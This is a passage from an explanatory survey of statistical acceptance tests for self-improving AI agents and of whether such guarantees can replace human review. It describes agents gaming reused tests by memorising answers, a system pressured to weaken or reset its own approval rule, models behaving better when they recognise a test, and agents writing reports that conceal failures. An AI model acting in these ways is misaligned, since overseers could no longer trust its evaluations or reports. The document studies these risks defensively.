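*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies the betting argument used in monitoring to the decision to accept a change. The incumbent and the candidate attempt the same cases, and the test ignores every case that both get right or both get wrong. On each remaining case, the gambler bets half their wealth on the candidate. A win multiplies wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5, so the average multiplier is at most 1 if the candidate is no better than the incumbent. PACE accepts the candidate once wealth reaches 20 times its starting value and rejects it if the cases run out first. By Ville's inequality, a candidate no better than the incumbent has at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

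Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. With one early loss the candidate needs ten wins, and with two it needs eleven. In the example with ten disagreements, it can pass only by winning the first eight, which a useless candidate does once in 256 tries. But a candidate that wins 80% of the disagreements, a true improvement of 15 points, passes only 17% of the time, whereas greedy acceptance would adopt it 97% of the time.

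A larger test set helps strong candidates more than weak ones. When half the wealth is bet on each disagreement, the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of them. If the candidate wins 60%, the wealth has less than an even chance of ever reaching 20, even with unlimited cases.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 language models that revised their own instructions for solving school mathematics problems. Each decision was based on 40 reused questions, and a separate set of 120 measured whether the accepted changes had helped. In one experiment, the starting instructions included a harmful line, so each run offered one large improvement among many useless edits. PACE accepted only that improvement in every run. Greedy acceptance adopted three or more changes per run, of which 30–42% didn't help. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, both rules raised accuracy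 by 57 points. For the model with 3 billion, PACE gained 74 points with little variation between runs, while greedy acceptance gained 54 on average and varied widely.

In a second experiment, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied randomly. Greedy acceptance adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72–100% were useless. The smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. The largest model's accuracy did not fall, but none of its adopted changes helped. PACE accepted an average of fewer than one change every three runs.

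These results support statistical testing in general more than PACE's version of it. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of cases did just as well in the first experiment and almost as well in the second. PACE's advantage is that it can stop early, and it used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance. However, it gained only 14 of the 18 points available from a smaller improvement.

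PACE's 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, and an agent that proposes changes all day will quickly test many candidates. Over 100 independent tests of useless candidates, each with a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

Reusing the questions can undermine even the limit for one candidate, because the proof assumes that a useless candidate wins at most half of the disagreements. An agent that has learned from its failures on the 40 questions might write the answers to eight of them into its instructions. It would win those eight cases and could pass without being any better on new questions. ZayxShawn leaves the effect of reuse to experiments and doesn't claim to prove that the whole loop is safe.

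### Statistical Gödel Machines: one error budget for the whole run

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, rewrites itself only after formally proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are very hard to obtain for systems that learn from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) accepts statistical evidence instead, but limits the chance of even one false acceptance over the system's lifetime.

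They do this by dividing an error budget among successive tests, just as one would divide the false-alarm budget of a monitor that restarts after each alarm. If the total is 0.05, for example, test k can have the level 0.05/[k(k + 1)]. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), all but the first term cancel when we add up the levels, and the total is exactly 0.05.

Given everything that happened before test k, the chance that the test accepts a useless candidate is at most its level. The chance that at least one test does so is therefore at most the sum of the levels, which is 5%. This bound doesn't require the tests to be independent, so each candidate can depend on all the earlier results.

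| Test | Level | Wealth needed | Straight wins needed with PACE's bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 120 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 2,200 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 202,000 | 31 |

The evidence needed grows slowly, but a fixed limit on the number of cases makes the stricter tests hard to pass. Wu and colleagues calculated that, with at most 512 cases, the chance of accepting a small improvement was 28.7% at a level of 0.05 and 4.6% at the stricter level of the tenth test. A better bet could raise the latter to at most 14.6%, the limit for any test with 512 cases at that level.

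Wu and colleagues also prove that if the evidence from each test stays bounded in a certain sense, such a system accepts only finitely many changes, however long it runs. The system can avoid this limit by gathering more evidence over time. They credit Feng and colleagues with noticing earlier that a strict approval policy gradually loses its ability to approve anything.

In 2,000 runs of an experiment by Wu and colleagues, a program adjusted its own settings for numerical integration over 40 rounds. When each change was judged on eight test cases, 76.5% of the runs included a false acceptance. With the error budget, no runs did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took 8.9 times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test for each candidate also produced no false acceptances, with slightly fewer evaluations than the error budget.

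The difference was clearer in simulated data, where the error budget cut the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect, so preventing them avoided little loss of performance. When improvements were small, the budget also cut the number of useful changes accepted from 1.3 per run to 0.3. An error budget is therefore worth using mainly when a single bad change would be serious or hard to reverse.

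Wu and colleagues also ran the method on a real image classifier. The first candidate, which trained at a lower learning rate, beat the incumbent on 3,941 of 25,000 test draws and lost on 954, so the system adopted it. The next candidate had looked 0.4 points better on development data, but it won 401 draws and lost 405, so the system rejected it. Each test took about half a minute of computing, compared with four hours for all the training. The run shows that the procedure works in practice, but two decisions are too few to measure an error rate. The revised paper no longer counts several improvements from earlier experiments as certified, because the published bounds didn't support them.

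Both tests used random samples from the same pool of about 50,000 labelled images. This is valid if the candidate is fixed before the sample is drawn, but the guarantee then covers only accuracy on that pool. A system that gradually memorised the pool would correctly pass every test yet be no better on new images.

### TRUST: limiting the share of bad updates

Many systems can tolerate a bad update if most of the others are good. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) propose a method called TRUST that keeps the expected share of accepted updates that are bad at or below a budget q. An update is bad if it loses at least ε, a tolerance the user sets.

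With q = 0.30 and 30 planned rounds, each round gets a level of 0.01 by default. If the system has accepted R updates, the next test uses a level of 0.01 × (R + 1). The first test therefore requires a wealth of 100, and the next test after four acceptances requires 20. Tests get easier as the system accepts more updates because one mistake is then a smaller share of the total accepted.

The guarantee follows in three steps:

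1. If the system accepts a bad update after R earlier acceptances, the final number of acceptances is at least R + 1. That update therefore adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the share of bad ones.
2. A bad candidate passes with probability at most 0.01 × (R + 1), so each round adds at most 0.01 to the expected share.
3. Thirty rounds add at most 0.30.

TRUST also lets a language model move budget towards promising candidates. This can't break the guarantee, because the model sets each candidate's budget before receiving that candidate's test results and can't exceed the total budget.

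Gao and colleagues compared the methods on two question-answering benchmarks, HotpotQA and DROP, and on the programming benchmark APPS. The agents changed their harness, meaning the instructions, memory and workflow around a fixed language model. Each run lasted 30 rounds, with 40 cases per round drawn from a pool of 200. The true effect was measured on 300 other cases. The tolerance was ten percentage points. The table shows the average gain in points over five runs and the share of accepted updates that did not improve results on the 300 cases.

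| Benchmark and model | Gain, greedy | Gain, PACE | Gain, TRUST | No improvement, greedy | No improvement, TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 7.9 | 10.2 | 11.6 | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 20.7 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 44.7% | 0% |
| DROP, DeepSeek | 36.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 35.3% | 0% |
| DROP, Qwen | 15.2 | 13.2 | 17.2 | 37.4% | 0% |
| APPS, DeepSeek | 33.9 | 28.7 | 34.6 | 41.1% | 0% |
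| APPS, Qwen | 28.0 | 26.2 | 26.5 | 50.4% | 6.7% |

On average, the share of useless acceptances fell from 45.59% with greedy acceptance to 2.78% with TRUST. Greedy acceptance still gained more in two of the six settings, and its average gain of 23.6 points was close to TRUST's 24.8. It partly made up for its mistakes by adopting about half of the real improvements, compared with one in seven for TRUST. The two methods differed more in stability, with the biggest fall from an earlier peak averaging 5.0 points for greedy acceptance and 0.05 for TRUST.

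Greedy acceptance can adopt a harmful change on very little evidence. In round 17 of a programming run, a candidate did better on four problems, worse on two and the same on 34. The average score rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the agent adopted the change, which lowered its score on the 300 held-out problems. With PACE's bets, four wins and two losses could not have raised wealth above 5.1.

Gao and colleagues gave two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine a total error budget of 50%, yet one accepted no updates and the other accepted only three in 30 runs. The small samples explain much of this. With 40 cases and the simplest bound that Wu and colleagues describe, a candidate needs an observed gain of more than 32 points to pass the first round and 47 to pass the tenth. Betting tests can need much less evidence when the two systems being compared agree on most cases. The comparison therefore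 shows that this bound suits small tests poorly, but not that every lifetime error budget would block progress.

### What TRUST's guarantee leaves out

TRUST's measured results are much better than its guarantee. With these settings, the theorem allows three in ten accepted updates to lose ten points or more. It places no limit on smaller losses, so bio-creep is still possible, and ten accepted updates could each lose five points without any of them counting as bad. The tolerance helps TRUST accept updates based on small samples, because even a tie is evidence against a ten-point loss, but it also means the theorem can't guarantee that the system improves.

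The correction for reused cases is also a guess. TRUST requires a better result on cases that may have appeared in earlier rounds, and the parameter β sets how much better. In the main experiments β was 0.01, which allows for scores on reused cases that are two percentage points too high. By the eleventh round, about 89% of the pool had already appeared, so almost the whole test depended on this allowance.

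Two points may be too little, because one of the permitted edits stores up to three past cases in the agent's memory. If the agent failed three of the 40 cases in the first round and now remembers their answers, its average on those 40 rises by 7.5 points without any improvement elsewhere. Once all 200 cases have appeared, the same edit adds only 1.5 points. The agent also picks the best of three proposals using 20 cases from the previous round, which favours proposals that happen to suit those cases.

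In one setting, the share of useless acceptances was 23.3% with no correction and zero with β = 0.03, while the gain was highest at β = 0.01. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot find the right value from the data. A developer could estimate it by testing some candidates on both old and new cases, but that would use some of the labels that reuse was meant to save.

### Losses on tasks that used to work

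An agent that learns from its failures may get worse at tasks it could already do. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider the gain and the loss separately. Suppose the current agent fails 20% of tasks, and a changed version improves on those enough to add six percentage points to the overall success rate. If results on the other 80% change by at most five points on average, the overall loss is at most 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, so the changed version is better overall by at least two points.

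To be safe, the basic rule assumes that the whole permitted change is a loss, so it can't approve any candidate once the agent's success rate reaches a certain limit. If the permitted change is five points and measurement errors add up to three, that limit is about 92%, even though the agent might still be able to improve. A second rule raises the limit by using evidence on the losses each candidate actually causes. Near a perfect score, the remaining gains are small, so confirming them can take more and more test cases.

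### A limit on what the system can become

Another way to make reuse safe is to limit the range of models that the system can reach through its own changes. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang and colleagues measure the range of all the reachable models by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the models can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. If this dimension is finite, enough data will identify a nearly best model whatever the distribution, but if it is infinite, no amount of data is enough for every distribution.

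For example, a system might classify points on a line by the sign of a polynomial and raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score. With no limit on the degree, the system can eventually fit any set of labels, including random ones, even though each step looks sensible. A good fit is then no longer evidence of how well the system will classify new cases.

Wang and colleagues propose a rule that accepts a candidate model only if it meets two conditions. It must belong to a family of models with limited VC dimension, and that family must be chosen before anyone looks at the test data. It must also reduce the measured error by at least 2e + τ, where e bounds the measurement error for every model in the family and τ is the required improvement. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. The system can reuse one test set any number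 of times because the bound e holds for every model it could propose.

This safety requires either large improvements or many test cases. Leaving out constants, e is about √((K + log(1/δ))/n) for a VC dimension of K, n test cases and a failure probability of δ. With K = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, e is about 0.10, so a candidate would have to reduce the error rate by more than 20 percentage points. Large neural networks can have a VC dimension far above 100. The theorem also assumes independent data from one fixed distribution. The theorem is therefore more useful as a warning about unlimited growth than as a test a developer could run on a language model.

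### Updates that change the tasks

All these methods compare two versions on the same cases, but adopting a new version can change which cases arrive. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, subtracts an allowance for this performative effect:

certified gain = lower bound on the measured gain − ε × W₁.

W₁ is the earth mover's distance between the two versions' rewards on the test tasks, and ε here is the assumed sensitivity of the world to the update. If the lower bound is 0.04 and the distance is 0.06, the certified gain is 0.01 at ε = 0.5 and −0.008 at ε = 0.8. With no tolerance for losses, the system would adopt the candidate in the first case and keep the incumbent in the second. The distance is never smaller than the average gain, so no candidate could pass at ε = 1 or above.

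The developer has to know ε, which is as hard to determine here as in performative risk control. W₁ is also a questionable measure of the shift, since it compares rewards on test tasks before any user has responded. If a new version earns the same rewards in the test but leads users to give it harder work, W₁ is zero and the formula subtracts nothing.

Sengupta says that the statistical parts come from published results and that nobody has proved their combination safe when the agent generates its own proposals and data. With two strong language models, the full system solved four or five more of 52 software tasks than a control version did. But those runs left out this certificate because it took too long to compute, so they don't show whether it works.

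### A fixed goal and an evaluator the system can't change

A series of certified improvements adds up to progress only if every test measures the same thing. Suppose three successive versions score 70, 72 and 60 on one test and 70, 50 and 55 on another. If the developer uses the first test for the first update and the second test for the second, both updates pass, yet the final version scores lower than the original on both tests. Wu and colleagues therefore promise steady improvement only for a fixed goal and a fixed distribution of cases, and a change in either requires a new argument.

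The system must also be unable to alter the test. Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, access to the confirmation data and the record of the error budget outside the part that the system may edit. The record needs this protection because if a restart reset the test counter from ten to one, the wealth needed would drop from 2,200 to 40 and the lifetime limit of 5% would no longer hold. The count must also include failed and interrupted tests.

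Wang and colleagues point out that a system rewarded for higher scores may come under pressure to weaken the rule that blocks its changes. A second rule could protect the first, but that rule would need protection too. They suggest making the rule impossible to change, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the rule to preserve the same limit. They don't claim to have a general solution. For a coding agent, outside enforcement could mean keeping the test runner, confirmation labels and test counter on a machine where the agent has no permission to write.

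## Can a statistical guarantee replace a human check?

Even a system with calibrated escalation, a working alarm and carefully tested updates leaves most of its outputs unread. The argument for accepting this has four premises:

1. People can measure the harm that matters.
2. The guarantee's assumptions hold while the system is in use.
3. Average risk is the right standard.
4. Someone finds and repairs the remaining errors in time.

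If all four premises are true, having a person read every output costs a lot and adds little safety. But they are true of only some uses of AI. Human reviewers also make mistakes, so it's fair to hold them to the same standard.

### Measuring rare harm

Disasters, unlike misrouted bug reports, are too rare for a developer to count. Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

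Certifying a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million trials without a failure, or 4.7 million if one trial fails. At one minute per human judgment, three million trials would take one person about 28 years of full-time work. Split conformal prediction needs a third as many labels, but its guarantee holds only on average over random draws of the calibration set. The trials must also be independent, so three million steps from 1,000 agent sessions don't count as three million trials, because steps within a session depend on each other.

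Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. Anthropic's internal monitor screened more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, and at that rate about 1,000 of them would have been failures.

One reply is to use two layers of checks. Certifying that a layer misses no more than one dangerous action in 1,000 takes about 3,000 dangerous test cases. If two layers each miss one in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss only one in a million. But if the second layer misses 10% of what the first one missed, because both overlook the same kind of problem, both miss one in 10,000. Estimating that overlap requires examples of the first layer's misses, which are rare.

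A better reply is to make the disaster impossible. An agent without permission to delete the production database can't delete it, so no one needs to estimate how often it would try. This works only for dangers that someone has thought of and can block without making the agent useless.

Human review is subject to the same limit. It takes millions of examples to show that a reviewer misses fewer than one dangerous action in a million.

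### Models that recognise a test

The guarantees also assume that a system behaves in use as it did in testing. This assumption can fail if a language model recognises a test and behaves better during it. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with the model), which says the model generally behaved "unusually well" after recognising a test.

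The problem has continued with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Transformer reports that mentions of being evaluated appeared much more often in Astra's reasoning than in that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

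Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, which bounds its failure rate in tests at 0.1%. If it recognised 90% of them as tests and behaved perfectly in those, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the bound on its failure rate there is 1%. If it recognised 99%, the bound is 10%. Evaluators can count how often the model mentions being tested, but it may also recognise tests without mentioning them, so they don't know which bound applies.

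Random audits of real work avoid much of this problem. If software draws the audit sample after the agent has acted, the agent can't behave differently in the sampled cases. The auditor must still be able to recognise a failure, though, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents sometimes write reports that conceal one. Audits also can't show how an agent would behave in a dangerous situation that hasn't come up.

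### Guarantees that interfere with one another

A deployment might use five of the tools at once. If each guarantee fails with probability at most 5%, all five hold with probability at least 75%, provided that running the tools together doesn't violate any tool's assumptions, which it often does.

Suppose a developer has calibrated an escalation threshold for the current model, reviewers correct every case they receive, and the same cases go to reviewers after an update.

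| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 600 automated cases | 30 (5%) | 48 (8%) |
| Wrong proposals among 400 escalated cases | 160 (40%) | 100 (25%) |
| All wrong answers | 190 | 148 |
| Wrong answers that take effect | 30 | 48 |

An acceptance test that compares overall accuracy would correctly find that the candidate is more accurate. But most of the improvement is in cases that people were going to correct anyway, and the number of errors that take effect rises by 60%. The test should compare the errors that take effect instead.

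*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) looks at how to combine safety checks on a single action. One common method adds up risk scores and blocks the action if the total is too high. In an example from one vendor's documentation, a message judged 85% likely to be a request for credentials scores only 0.38 in total, below the 0.6 needed to quarantine it. Zabolotnii proposes requiring every mandatory check to pass and counting an unknown result as a failure.

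In 174 constructed cases involving a coding agent, a scoring rule with published example weights let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. When tuned in hindsight, the scoring rule exactly matched a stricter rule. Both rules then let through 35 of 79 faults in new cases written by another company's model, and no way of combining checks can catch a fault that none of them looks for.

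### Groups, shared failures and severe losses

An average error rate can hide a high rate in one group unless the developer calibrates each group separately. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) warns that a single accuracy figure can mislead, and gives the example of live facial recognition, where performance claims sometimes omit results for different demographic groups. It calls on regulators to require subgroup analysis and measures of uncertainty.

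An average also doesn't show whether errors happen together. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions with an average risk of 1%. That could mean about 100 scattered errors, which an appeals office could handle, or a 1% chance that a faulty update makes all 10,000 decisions wrong. Both cases satisfy the same marginal guarantee, though a hospital or a benefits agency would not consider them equivalent.

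An expected loss can reflect how bad each outcome is, for example by assigning a loss of 1 to an ordinary error and 10,000 to a disaster. But giving disasters more weight brings back the problem of measuring them. Conformal risk control includes the worst possible loss in its estimate as one extra case. With a tolerance of 0.1, it therefore needs at least 10,000/0.1 − 1 = 99,999 calibration cases, even if none of them shows any loss.

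For someone facing one serious decision, a statistical guarantee offers only an average over other people's cases. If only accuracy matters, that is a weak argument for human review, since a doctor's or judge's record is also an average over other people's cases. It is a better argument if the person is owed an explanation or someone to appeal to.

### Errors that nobody can undo

In the earlier audit example, the rise in the error rate caused about 96 extra errors before the alarm. If these are misrouted bug reports, staff can send them to the right team.

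*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives a larger example of repair, in which regulators were able to reset the market after the flash crash of 2010. Financial markets now have tripwires that halt trading when algorithms behave unusually. But restoring a system doesn't always undo its effects on the outside world, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists such lasting effects as a separate kind of agent failure. For example, restoring a company's files from a backup won't recall a confidential one that an agent has emailed to a customer.

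Actions like that need a human or automated check beforehand, and a later audit or alarm can't take its place. Zabolotnii argues that if the check is human, a qualified reviewer must be able to respond before the deadline. Otherwise the system should wait or stop, and never treat silence as approval.

### How often reviewers catch errors

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

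Detection rose with skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, but each of those groups had only six or seven people. It also depended on the previous task. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer's miss rate isn't stable. If software reveals each planted error as soon as a reviewer has missed it, the reviewer may be unusually alert for the next one, and the measured miss rate will then be too low.

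Medical studies have found that wrong advice from a machine can mislead even experts, an effect called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, and 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set were wrong, so the figures may not carry over to real clinics.

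Training doesn't remove the effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. Doctors given correct advice scored 84.9%, while those given advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the average loss on them was about 28 points.

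*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers some evidence on the other side. It compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't and found no detectable difference, so the assisted doctors probably weren't just copying. But the trial didn't test how they would respond to bad advice, which is what matters for a human check.

Better displays may not be enough to make human checks more accurate. In the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

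These experiments are mostly small and deliberately use errors that are hard to spot or unusually common, so they don't give a miss rate for professional reviewers in general. But they show that a company can't assume the rate is close to zero, and that asking reviewers how confident they are is a poor way to estimate it.

### The limits of adding a person

Crootof and colleagues criticise lawmakers for falling into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that algorithms are fast and consistent but inflexible, and that people are flexible but slow and inconsistent, so they add a person to the system and expect it to have the strengths of both. It can equally well have the weaknesses of both, with a person who slows the algorithm down, makes its decisions less consistent and has too little time to use any judgment.

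*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors got little benefit from access to a language model that did better by itself. Their median score on written cases was 76%, against 74% for doctors without access. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors.

Crootof and colleagues argue for regulating the whole human-machine system, not for taking people out of the loop. They say lawmakers should first decide what the person is there to do. Besides correcting errors, a person can give reasons for a decision, treat the people affected with dignity, take responsibility, or deliberately slow the process down. A statistical guarantee can replace some of the error correction but none of these other roles.

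They also point out that a US government agency may want a person involved because this makes its decisions harder to challenge on procedural grounds. That person could satisfy a court without catching any errors.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that people can "effectively" oversee these systems while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

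- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, but it doesn't require a person to approve every output. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Calibrated escalation could therefore be part of a lawful system, but a low error rate wouldn't be enough if nobody could intervene.

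These rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready.

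It's unclear how a regulator would test whether human oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that traditional compliance tests can't easily measure this. *Automation bias in the AI Act* says that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. A deployer could at least report how many planted errors its reviewers catch, which is more informative than reporting that it employs reviewers.

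### The case for a person in every decision

A human check doesn't have to be reliable to be worth its cost. It pays when

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance of an error, d the share of errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, L the cost of an error and c the cost of the check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which a full check takes 27 minutes and an error that slips through costs ten hours. If the check catches everything, it pays when the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. The paper tested AI reviewers, but the arithmetic also works for people. A reviewer who catches only 39% of errors is worth the time when the error rate is above about 11%.

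If an error wastes 10,000 hours, the same reviewer is worth the time even at an error rate of about one in 9,000. Few developers could rule out such a rate for an agent that takes irreversible actions, especially if it behaves differently in tests. A person can also refuse an action for a reason that nobody included in the loss function. This benefit is hard to quantify, but no calibration set can provide it.

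This is a much better argument for carefully reviewing a few consequential decisions than for approving hundreds of prompts a day. As the number of approvals grows, d falls, and the person's only remaining role may be to take the blame.

### The case for calibrated automation

Reviewers have limited time, and reading everything quickly may be a bad use of it. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Fixing the defect may account for part of the difference, but slower reading plausibly catches more.

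The earlier bug-report system made 32 errors in its 800 confident cases and 60 in its 200 least confident ones. If reviewers have 100 hours, they could spend six minutes on each of the 1,000 cases and catch 40% of the errors, leaving about 55. They could instead spend half an hour on each of the 200 least confident cases and catch 90% of the errors there, leaving 38 in total. The detection rates are invented, but with these rates, reviewing a fifth of the cases carefully leaves fewer errors than reviewing all of them quickly.

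The reduction in human checking depends on how well the system's confidence separates good answers from bad ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

It also depends on noticing when the confidence scores stop working. After the product was renamed, the 800 confident cases contained 96 errors instead of 32. Reading only the escalated cases, previously the better policy, would then leave 102 errors, compared with about 94 if the reviewers read everything quickly. The reviewers would have to spend some of their 100 hours on random audits to discover this.
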